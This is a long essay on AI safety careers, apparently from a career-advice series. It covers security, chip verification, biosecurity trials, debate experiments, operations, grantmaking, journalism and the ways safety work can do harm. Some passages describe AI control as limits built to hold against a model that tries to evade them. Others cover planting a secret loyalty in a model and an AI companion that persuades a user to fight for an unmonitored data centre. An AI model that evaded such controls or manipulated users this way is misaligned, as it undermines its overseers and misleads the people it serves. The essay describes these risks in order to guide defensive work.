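People in jobs where results come slowly can create some feedback for themselves. Before sending each memo about a clause in a bill, a legislator's adviser could write down the chance that the clause will change without the memo and the chance that it will change with the memo. After 20 memos, the adviser would have some idea of whether clauses change as often as predicted. The chance of a change without the memo remains a guess, though an honest colleague on the committee can help improve it. This method measures the adviser's influence but not whether the changes were good.

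The doubt is therefore a good reason to choose between policy jobs, but a weaker reason to avoid them all. People who get discouraged or judge poorly when they can't see results are better suited to testing or enforcement. Drafting and negotiation suit people who can work on a text for years and still admit it was the wrong one if the evidence shows that.

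## Jobs for experts in security, hardware, biology, social science and philosophy

The technology specialists Marieke would rely on may well have a background in computer security rather than machine learning. Chip engineers, virologists and psychologists also have skills that AI researchers can't pick up quickly, though some of these professions have far more openings than others.

### Guarding models against thieves and saboteurs

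A security engineer at an AI company does much the same work as one at a bank. They control who can access the most valuable computers, watch for unusual transfers and attack their own systems to find weak points. At an AI company, they mainly guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model can do. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes exotic ways to steal weights, such as reading faint signals from the chips, and mundane ones, such as an employee copying files to a personal account.

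AI control, a newer branch of this work, treats the model as a possible attacker. A model may have access to more systems than any single employee, and it can act faster than people can step in. Specialists therefore design limits and alarms that should work even if the model tries to get around them. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of such safeguards failing.

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky distinguished confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means outsiders can't get a company's secrets, including its model weights. Integrity means nobody can tamper with its systems, for example by giving a model a secret loyalty to someone else. Karnofsky had long emphasised theft but was starting to think integrity deserved more attention. If only three of ten companies with similar models are secure, a thief will steal from one of the other seven, but saboteurs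 who get into those seven still leave three models that people can trust.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each of ten companies has a 90% chance of keeping thieves out, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An engineer who raises one company's chance to 95% raises the combined chance only to about 37%. If each company has a 30% chance of keeping saboteurs out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 - 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An engineer who makes one company safer from sabotage adds to the expected number of trustworthy models whatever the other nine do.

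This assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same flawed software. The case for integrity is also weaker when one company is far ahead, because a thief can't get an equally good model anywhere else. And having three honest models does little to help an army that has already bought one of the other seven.

Wiblin objected that fear of sabotage might be useful. If the United States and China each suspected that the other had tampered with its models, both might hesitate to race ahead. Karnofsky thought they might just as easily race ahead anyway, each expecting the other to do so. He added that he isn't a security expert, so his distinction is more useful for comparing jobs than as advice on how to do them.

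Most security professionals need little machine learning to start. 80,000 Hours thinks they can learn the relevant ideas by themselves or at work, much more easily than an AI researcher could become a security expert. It reports that the people in shortest supply are those who work on infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and those who know both security and modern AI in depth. But a new hire's colleagues may have no security experience, so the new hire may get little feedback and build something that hardly anyone uses.

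### Whether AI will replace the people who find flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first worked with a small group of partners to scan critical infrastructure and repair faults on a vast scale. Eight weeks later it released a public version, Fable, but within days the US government, citing national security, forced the company to disable it. Someone about to spend years learning to find software flaws might now reasonably wonder whether the training is still worthwhile.

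Finding a flaw is only the first step, though. Suppose a hospital group used to hear about 20 serious flaws a month and repair them all. Now an AI model finds 200 a month, and the staff can safely test and install only 60 repairs. Another person who finds flaws would only add to the backlog of 140. A specialist would help more by working out which flaws an attacker could reach, or by redesigning the network so that most of them are out of reach. AI will probably take over more of that work too, so this advantage may not last.

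AI control looks more secure as a career, because a company can't safely let a model design all of its own limits. It could use a different model, but someone would still have to decide how far to trust that one. Senior security roles have grown much faster than junior ones, which gives this view some support. An engineer who has defended a large network against a foreign intelligence service is in a stronger position than one who mainly scans code for familiar mistakes.

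The Generator Residency has a new paid fellowship, M3, for senior security professionals. cleverhack also lists an AI Security Bootcamp in San Francisco in January 2027, but applications have closed.

### Checking chips and agreements

Countries are unlikely to keep an agreement to limit AI training if they can't check one another's compliance. 80,000 Hours describes several tools that engineers could build for this, including packaging that reports tampering and chips that send signed messages to prove their identity and location. The tools have to work against a government determined to cheat.

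One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This fails if a smuggler has copied the key into another device, so hardware security specialists have to try to extract the key before smugglers do and fix the weaknesses they find.

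Someone from arms control would know more about inspections. Suppose a company declares that a data centre holds 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 of them. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 10, the chance is about 26%. The inspector needs an AI specialist's help to judge whether 10 missing chips matter, because that depends on what they could train. The inspector's own expertise is in agreeing beforehand on which explanations are innocent, such as a chip being away for repair.

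No treaty limits AI training yet, so these methods haven't been tested against a government with a strong reason to defeat them. Engineers who join now may spend years preparing for an agreement that never comes. But Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers do this work, and diplomats would struggle to negotiate limits that nobody could check. A chip engineer needs to learn roughly how companies use large numbers of chips for training, but not how to train a model.

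### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biologists can find out whether AI models would help someone make a dangerous virus. Computer-based tests suggest that they might. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without training who used AI did better than experts on several sets of questions, according to Scale AI, which helped run the study. But answering biology questions is very different from doing lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

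In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and left the other 76 with only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

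Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group), though the difference could be due to chance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

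This is only moderately reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%). The models have also improved a great deal since then.

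*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* includes another objection, that experts are the people to worry about because AI will make them dangerous sooner than it will novices. A trial with experts would tell us more about that danger, but it would be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to judge in new research than in an established procedure.

The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR would like such trials to happen about twice a year and thinks the main obstacle is finding people, especially excellent operations staff, rather than money. Running a trial requires biological judgement throughout. For example, when limits on the supplied DNA made the target for virus production unrealistic, the team cut the target to a fifth of its original level before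 anyone analysing the results knew which samples came from AI users. Biologists doing this work need to know how to get good answers from a model and recognise bad ones, which takes much less time to learn than machine learning.

### Experiments on human judgement

People who judge an AI's answers during training can pass on their own mistakes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that the field therefore needed researchers who know how people reason and how to run careful experiments on them. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, but feared that debate would help good judges and make biased ones worse.

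"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, suggested experiments to test how well people can judge debates between AI systems. AI systems couldn't yet argue well enough, so people would take their place in the debates, and the experimenters wouldn't need any machine learning. The paper invited psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help, and OpenAI, where Irving and Askell both worked, advertised full-time jobs.

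Only a few such jobs appeared in the next few years, and they mostly suited people with doctorates who had run large experiments and could also program. AI systems then became good enough to do the arguing themselves, so experimenters no longer needed people to stand in for them.

The research has had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser slightly lowered it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping human judges in two studies and found no overall advantage.

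In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. They picked scientific subjects that few people know much about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve, but people became more confident. Groups did best when they voted and gave more weight to the more confident members, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

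Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because companies would like to replace slow human judges with AI.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, is still a poor supervisor for anything dangerous. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. Even so, a company could use the finding that a lone AI adviser makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Psychologists are well placed to discover things like this because they know to measure what people believed beforehand.

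Specialists in how people work with machines have a related problem to solve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. Someone who approves 300 correct actions in a row may stop reading them properly before the first bad one. An expert might add known mistakes to the queue and measure how many the supervisor catches. The paper offers an argument and some design proposals but no trial, so experimenters still have plenty to do.

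Irving has continued this work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper he co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, discusses the difficulty of supervising AI agents. Xavier Roberts-Gaal, a psychologist at Harvard, also worked on the biology trial, and his work on both projects shows how well experience with human experiments transfers. UK AISI has since advertised jobs on its Human Influence team, which studies how AI changes people's attitudes.

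### Economists and philosophers

Academics can sometimes contribute without leaving their university. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million fund, which went to 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications. One went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They want to know what changes when whoever sets the rules can also decide what an AI remembers. For example, a company can erase a model's memory of a test and run the test again, which it couldn't do with an employee. It is too early to say whether this research will make AI safer.

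Economists could also study how AI changes who holds power. Governments depend on people's work and taxes, which gives ordinary people some influence over them, and that influence may shrink if AI does most of the work. It would be useful to find out which institutions could keep power widely spread when governments no longer need most people's labour. Forecasting which jobs will disappear is less useful, because a forecast doesn't lower AI risk by itself.

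One of the two main openings for philosophers is deciding how a model should behave. Askell, a philosopher, has worked on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Suppose a company tells its model to keep a product's faults confidential, and a customer asks whether the product is safe. A philosopher can propose a principle for such cases and look for examples where following it would lead to a terrible answer. They need enough technical knowledge to understand that a model may not follow the principle, and to help test whether it does.

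The other opening for philosophers is work on moral status, the question of whether a model's interests matter for its own sake. Karnofsky likes the proposal to let models leave conversations, which has little downside if models feel nothing and may spare them unpleasant experiences if they do. Work on moral status isn't automatically safety work, but it could help with another of Karnofsky's concerns, that an AI companion might persuade a devoted user to fight for its right to a data centre that nobody monitors. A philosopher could make this less likely to succeed by helping people tell fair claims from manipulative ones.

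Jobs for philosophers are scarce. 80,000 Hours lists the moral status of digital minds as an emerging priority, but none of its AI career paths is specifically for philosophers. The closest is probably macrostrategy research, which is a tiny field.

Several programmes accept people from these backgrounds. PIBBSS has run summer fellowships for researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and social science. ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, is open at any career stage to people with technical or other specialist knowledge. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and doesn't require experience in AI safety. Grants are an option for researchers who would rather stay where they are. UK AISI says its alignment fund awarded between £50,000 and £1 million per grant in 2025.

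### Languages and regional knowledge

Mandarin speakers were among the hardest people for employers to hire in 2025. AI translates well, so the ability to read a Chinese regulation is probably worth less than it was. AI can't as easily replace someone who knows which ministry's opinion matters, or who can tell a routine phrase in an official's speech from a change of policy.

In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that a clear American lead might make it easier to reach a deal with China, since neither side could then win by breaking it. Wiblin worried that an American attempt at total victory would make a pre-emptive war more likely. Judging either argument requires knowing how Chinese leaders would react, and Wiblin acknowledged that the subject was outside Karnofsky's area.

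Fluency in other languages is useful for testing AI systems. In June 2026 UK AISI released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. A native speaker can write the question the way a suspicious person would ask it, including slang and half-finished sentences.

### Telling a needed expert from a decorative one

Almost every field has questions relevant to AI risk, but employers who will pay someone to answer them are much harder to find. Few of the postings Zurek counted required legal, finance or data skills. The real need is somewhat larger, because small organisations often buy legal advice and accounting from outside firms. Still, an accountant who wants to work only on AI risk has few vacancies to choose from.

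Long experience doesn't always make it easier to move into AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications, all backgrounds that people in the field say they want. Thirteen people can't show what is typical, but their accounts cast doubt on the claim that a senior professional needs only a few weeks to learn the subject.

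A good test of whether a project needs an expert is whether the expert's objection would change what the project does. The biology trial had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the dangers of publishing the results and had to authorise publication. Without them, the team might have released something harmful. Suppose instead that a company invites a historian to speak about the Industrial Revolution a month after settling its policy on AI and jobs. Even an excellent talk won't change the policy.

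Before accepting a job, an expert can ask the employer which decision it expects them to change and when it will make that decision. They can also give a current AI model the problem they would work on and see what it gets wrong. If the model's answer is about as good as theirs, the employer doesn't need their textbook knowledge, though it may still need their contacts or practical skill. If a virologist notices that the model has recommended the wrong cells, that is a good reason to hire them.

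## Jobs in management, operations, funding and communication

METR would run more trials like the one with 153 novices if it could find the people, above all excellent operations staff. Biologists can't learn anything from such a trial unless someone books a laboratory, recruits and pays the participants, and keeps 39 sessions on schedule.

These jobs lower AI risk through other people's work. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that one good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers, because somebody can now run the recruitment, contracts and payroll. A grantmaker investigates projects and recommends which ones a funder should pay for, and so helps decide which projects exist. These effects can be large, but they depend on the work these jobs support being good. An excellent head of operations at the charity with the useless test of AI models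 would only help it produce more tests like that one.

### A manager for eight researchers

A research manager helps researchers plan their projects, notices when one is stuck, and deals with whatever is slowing the team down. The job is hard to fill because it requires a combination of management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with safety research, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026).

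Suppose eight researchers each produce one unit of useful work a year. A manager who raises everyone's output by 10% adds 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 units, while a ninth researcher adds 1. On this simple count, the manager would need to raise output by 12.5%, or manage ten people instead of eight, to match the ninth researcher.

The result changes once the comparison includes whoever would otherwise take each job. The numbers in the table are invented.

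| What the employer does if the person declines | Manager's counterfactual effect | Researcher's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves either post empty | 0.8 | 1 |
| Finds a researcher 90% as good, but no manager | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Finds that researcher, or a manager who raises output by 5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Finds that researcher, or a manager who raises output by 9% | 0.08 | 0.1 |

In the second row, which is closest to what employers describe, the manager adds eight times as much as the researcher. The advantage disappears if the next manager would raise output by 8.75% or more.

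The comparison also fails if the 10% is wrong, and nobody has measured it. If the manager's meetings and reports take two hours of each researcher's 40-hour week, the rest of the manager's help has to raise hourly output by almost 16% to leave a gain of 10%. A ninth researcher may also be worth far more than one unit if they can do something the other eight can't. And if the team's research does more harm than good, helping everyone work faster adds to the harm.

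Management in AI safety seems to have room for improvement. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and found that new ones typically get no training and learn by trial and error, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026). Someone who has managed people well in another field may therefore find it easier to add 10% here than in a company that already trains its managers.

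### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

Whether an operations job requires knowledge of AI safety depends on the work and the size of the organisation. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from other fields, because tasks like payroll are much the same everywhere, but they usually want programme managers and people who recruit or develop talent to know the field already. For example, someone who runs a fellowship has to judge whether a proposed project is worth a mentor's time. According to Zurek, almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, so an accountant without it has a better chance at a larger one.

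In 2026, generalist jobs drew hundreds of applicants, but employers said almost none were suitable. Two generalists trying to enter the field interviewed employers about this. One organisation told them it had received 670 applications for a single special projects job.

Employers often say hiring is hard because few experienced people share the mission. Zurek writes that most candidates are either junior people who are committed to it or experienced people who aren't. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* finds that few senior candidates have both the right career experience and enough knowledge of AI safety. This fits with organisations being able to fill finance jobs, where commitment and context matter less, from outside the field. But the evidence comes mostly from employers, and it may reflect their standards as much as the applicants.

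Kairos and Constellation, which run the Generator Residency, attribute the shortage of generalists to the lack of a training route. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, then a technical bootcamp, then a fellowship, while a generalist typically runs a university group and hopes that someone hires them. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* adds that generalists could once prove themselves by starting their own projects, but the field is now crowded and complicated enough to deter people without connections. Most university organisers still want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better. These reasons explain the lack of trained juniors well, but not the shortage of heads of operations, since a three-month programme can't replace ten years of running an organisation.

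A third possibility is that employers undervalue experience from elsewhere. Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed field-builders for decades, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has chapters in every state. The difficulty of finding these people is a better reason to search harder than to hire only insiders. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience also reported hearing repeatedly that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

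Some people do move into these jobs from outside the field. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes Joping Chai, who worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service before joining Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A few successes don't show how many equally good applicants employers rejected.

Employers may miss many good candidates because of how they read applications. One interviewee reported a speed of 30 seconds per CV, at which reading 670 CVs takes under six hours. At five minutes each, it would take 56 hours. CVs also seem to be poor evidence. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. An employer could learn more by giving a short, paid work test to 20 randomly chosen people it had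 rejected. If none passed, the shortage of good candidates would look real, but if four did, the employer's screening would be a large part of the problem.

The explanations probably apply to different jobs. The lack of a training route matters most for junior programme staff, while senior posts are hard to fill both because there is a real shortage of candidates and because employers can't recognise the value of unfamiliar experience.

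### Weeks of reading and years of judgement

One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This case supports the claim that a senior professional can learn the context in weeks, while judgement takes years to develop.

Someone who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand argued that learning this fast would require a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and that people who expect such fast learning have low standards. A newcomer can memorise a few bullet points about each view of AI risk and wrongly think they understand the people who hold it. Employers also promote staff, so someone hired to organise events may later decide what the organisation should do.

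Zurek, who came from organising effective altruism groups, calls the move into field-building "long and bumpy" even with a six-month fellowship and a good mentor. Some people expect such a move to take weeks and others much longer, perhaps partly because they are thinking of different jobs. An experienced personnel director could probably fix a charity's hiring process after three weeks of reading. The same person would need much longer to decide whether the charity should train more researchers or more policy advisers, because that depends on which dangers are most urgent and which projects are likely to work.

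### What the Generator Residency has produced

The first 27 people in the Generator Residency spent the summer of 2026 in Berkeley, where they proposed projects and carried them out with advice from experienced people.

Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and worked mostly on recruiting, from writing job descriptions to contacting candidates. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton planned a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a database that lets organisations share information, with applicants' consent, about promising people they have trained or interviewed. Chanden Climaco organised a weekend to interest 40 leading debaters in AI safety.

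Most of the projects recruit, train or match other people, so their effect on AI risk depends on what those people do afterwards. A workshop, for example, lowers the risk only if some participants later do useful work they wouldn't otherwise have done, and not if they mainly go on to run more workshops.

The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, so nobody can fully judge the programme before August 2027. Kairos (2026) calls the first cohort successful but gives no placement figures. Across all its programmes, Kairos identified about 80 participants who later took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It attributes many of these moves mainly to its own work, partly because a lot of the participants had attended no other programme. This is reasonable evidence that the programmes reach people early, but some of the 80 would have entered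 the field anyway.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos grew from three employees in January to 12 and was recruiting for ten more roles. The base salaries for these roles were $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, and more in expensive cities. One reader warned that Kairos was trying too many new things at once, and another worried that training more safety researchers might help AI companies move faster.

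### Deciding what gets funded

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. According to a disclosure in the review, Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the review's author.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and people in similar roles raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Split among 50 grantmakers, $1 billion would still be $20 million each.

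Part of a grantmaker's job is to read proposals, check the applicants' claims with people who know them, and write a recommendation. A grantmaker can also change a proposal, such as by funding only half of it or promising more money if the project reaches a certain goal. In active grantmaking, grantmakers look for work nobody is doing and try to find someone to do it. According to 80,000 Hours, while Hazell was at Coefficient, he suggested that a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The think tank had already considered the idea, and the advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

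Small grants occasionally fund projects that become large. The programme that became MATS was a side project in 2019, when Coefficient gave it a first grant of $250,000, and its first cohort had five fellows. The typical result is harder to know because funders choose their biggest successes as examples.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, he argued, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has advised another funder on grants, replied that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each, and asked why Coefficient didn't just give them the money.

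Muehlhauser answered that some organisations wanted money from other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them. He also expected new hires on his team to spend much of their time planning strategy and searching for founders.

The disagreement is partly about how much better a carefully investigated grant is than a quick one. Suppose a dollar given next year does 30% less good than a dollar given now, because less time remains before AI becomes dangerous. A quick grant now would then be better than a careful one next year if it did 80% as much good as a careful grant made now, but worse if it did only half as much. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore most serious for work that requires long searches and close attention, and less so for renewing grants to organisations the funder already knows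 well.

### Whether juniors should give away millions

80,000 Hours advises aspiring grantmakers to build knowledge and professional experience in other jobs first. Hazell, however, joined Coefficient straight after graduate school, and Muehlhauser says several colleagues hired at a similar stage directed a lot of money within 18 months. Both say experienced people are scarcer, because junior hires need managers. Hazell adds that a manager can review a researcher's paper before anyone else sees it, whereas a bad grant recommendation is harder to check quickly.

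Critics are particularly worried about grants for political advocacy. In 2025, the former head of an advocacy group that Coefficient had declined to fund compared the experience of grantmakers at five funders, and found nearly four times as much in research as in advocacy. The critic had an obvious grievance, and the count depended on rough judgements about people's careers.

A governance grantmaker who had started young gave Zurek three reasons to hire junior people: senior people are often more useful elsewhere, experienced outsiders haven't always done well, and advocates learn little from experience because they rarely find out which of their actions mattered. The third reason is overstated. If people learn so little from doing policy work, a junior grantmaker won't learn much from it either. An experienced legislative adviser at least knows when a committee will read a memo and which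 promises a campaigner can't keep.

A sensible compromise is to hire juniors where someone experienced has time to question their recommendations, and to require that at least some of the people judging political work have direct experience. More training would help too. *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven* argues for a grantmaking fellowship because funders keep their reasoning in private documents, so outsiders can't learn it by reading. One reader suggested bringing in experienced grantmakers from other fields, who would need to learn about AI safety but already know how to judge proposals and say no. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes reducing the load by separating ideas from people, so that someone with a good idea needn't also carry it out.

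Grantmaking suits people who like knowing a little about many projects. Grantmakers have to reject applicants whose careers may depend on the money, and few outsiders learn which grants they made. They also face adverse selection, because the proposals still looking for money include those that other funders turned down for good reasons. A newcomer who keeps finding promising proposals that others passed over should ask those funders why they declined.

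### Starting an organisation

There is little evidence of a shortage of founders. Zurek found only anecdotes, and guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, of which perhaps only a few achieve much. Muehlhauser says a lack of available founders limits Coefficient, but that its staff have had success finding them outside their usual circles. So although the usual route is through research fellowships, experienced founders from other fields may have better chances than that suggests.

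GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) describes a one-year salaried post for someone who wants to start an organisation or a large project within an existing one. The post comes with about $150,000 from partner funders, regular advice, and introductions to possible co-founders. The usual salary is £70,000 to £113,500 in London and $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington. GovAI takes no stake in what the person creates. It also counts a deliberate decision not to launch as an acceptable result, which is useful because a founder who has spent a year on a bad idea may otherwise feel obliged to continue.

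GovAI advertised the post in July 2026, so it is too early for results. Alumni of its earlier programmes founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for AI companies. These examples show that GovAI's alumni can start organisations, but not that the new post will help people do so.

GovAI would like to see new organisations, including one that would place security engineers in hospitals and water companies, which often know what protection they need but lack the staff to install it. Its founder would need to persuade hospital managers, recruit engineers and keep the project solvent, and knowing how to train a model would help very little with those tasks.

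### Journalism and public communication

Journalists can give legislators and the public facts that a company or government would rather not discuss. In 2025, for example, Transformer reported that the EU AI Office's safety unit still had no head. A member of the European Parliament could have used the report to ask the Commission why, but the story would have lowered AI risk only if somebody acted on it.

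A communications officer at a safety organisation might turn a 60-page evaluation into two pages that a minister can use, or prepare a researcher for an interview. A journalist must also be willing to report that the evaluation was flawed. Communications is a better fit for someone who would find it hard to embarrass their own side. Both fields have fellowships, including Tarbell for journalists and Frame for communicators.

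Public communication needs organisers as well as presenters. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) advertised for someone to support a video team of four. The work included finding and judging creative material, running an online community for viewers, and coordinating contractors and the people who appear in the videos.

Videos can change what people do. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how an AI in Context video about a scenario for the next few years of AI led Marais to try to move from freelance web design into AI safety. Marais was already worried about AI, so another video or article might have had the same effect a month later.

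Events may persuade more people than any campaign. Applications to SPAR, a research programme run by Kairos, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many people attributed their interest to Anthropic's Mythos model or the Hugging Face break-in. Most of them presumably heard about these from journalists or people explaining the news online. A communicator who can explain such an event accurately within a day may therefore do more good than one who spends the week on a general warning about AI. But working quickly makes mistakes more likely, and an exaggerated account of a break-in could make officials less willing to believe the next report.

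## Checking a particular job for harm

A communicator who exaggerates a break-in does harm through carelessness, but a safety job can also do harm when it is done well. In June 2026 Elias Schmied, who knew of no good list of these dangers for AI safety as a whole, wrote one. According to Schmied, safety work may speed up AI capabilities, lead to bad or polarising policy, reassure people falsely, shift power the wrong way, or damage relations with AI systems that may matter morally.

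Schmied still thinks there is a 60% chance that the field has been net positive. The list leaves out dangers that Schmied finds implausible, such as models learning to behave badly from stories about AI doom in their training data. It gives no odds for particular kinds of work, so applicants have to estimate them for the job they have been offered.

### How worried people helped to found the AI companies

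Schmied's most notorious example of speeding up AI is that people worried about AI risk contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI and only later became known for warning against it. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel.

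DeepMind's progress then alarmed other people. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Musk feared that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, both Altman and Musk had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, and had met Bostrom that year. They later helped found OpenAI.

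In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic, saying they wanted to put safety first. Several had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for making OpenAI's model bigger as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, in the hope of gaining time for safety. But after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed for larger models of their own.

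Defenders of these decisions say that somebody would have built such systems anyway, and that it is better for people who take the danger seriously to lead. Hao disputes that this was inevitable, because other companies and investors didn't invest heavily in scaling until after ChatGPT. But Google had invented the underlying technology, and its head of research wanted to train one giant model before ChatGPT's release. Different decisions therefore seem more likely to have delayed such systems by some years than to have prevented them, though nobody knows how long the delay would have been. The founders also had ordinary motives, such as money and scientific curiosity, so worries about safety don't fully explain the race or whatever caution the companies have shown.

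In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that AI developers can't agree to hold back, noting that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say AI is a huge and imminent danger. Anyone invited to help start a safer competitor should therefore ask which rivals will speed up in response, and whether anyone has tried to reach an agreement with them first.

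### Whether human feedback made AI safer or just more useful

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI because most simple plans for alignment depend on people evaluating what an AI does. He thought researchers would struggle to study harder problems, such as a model that misleads its evaluators, until the basic method worked. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

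Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged him in the comments. Habryka thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

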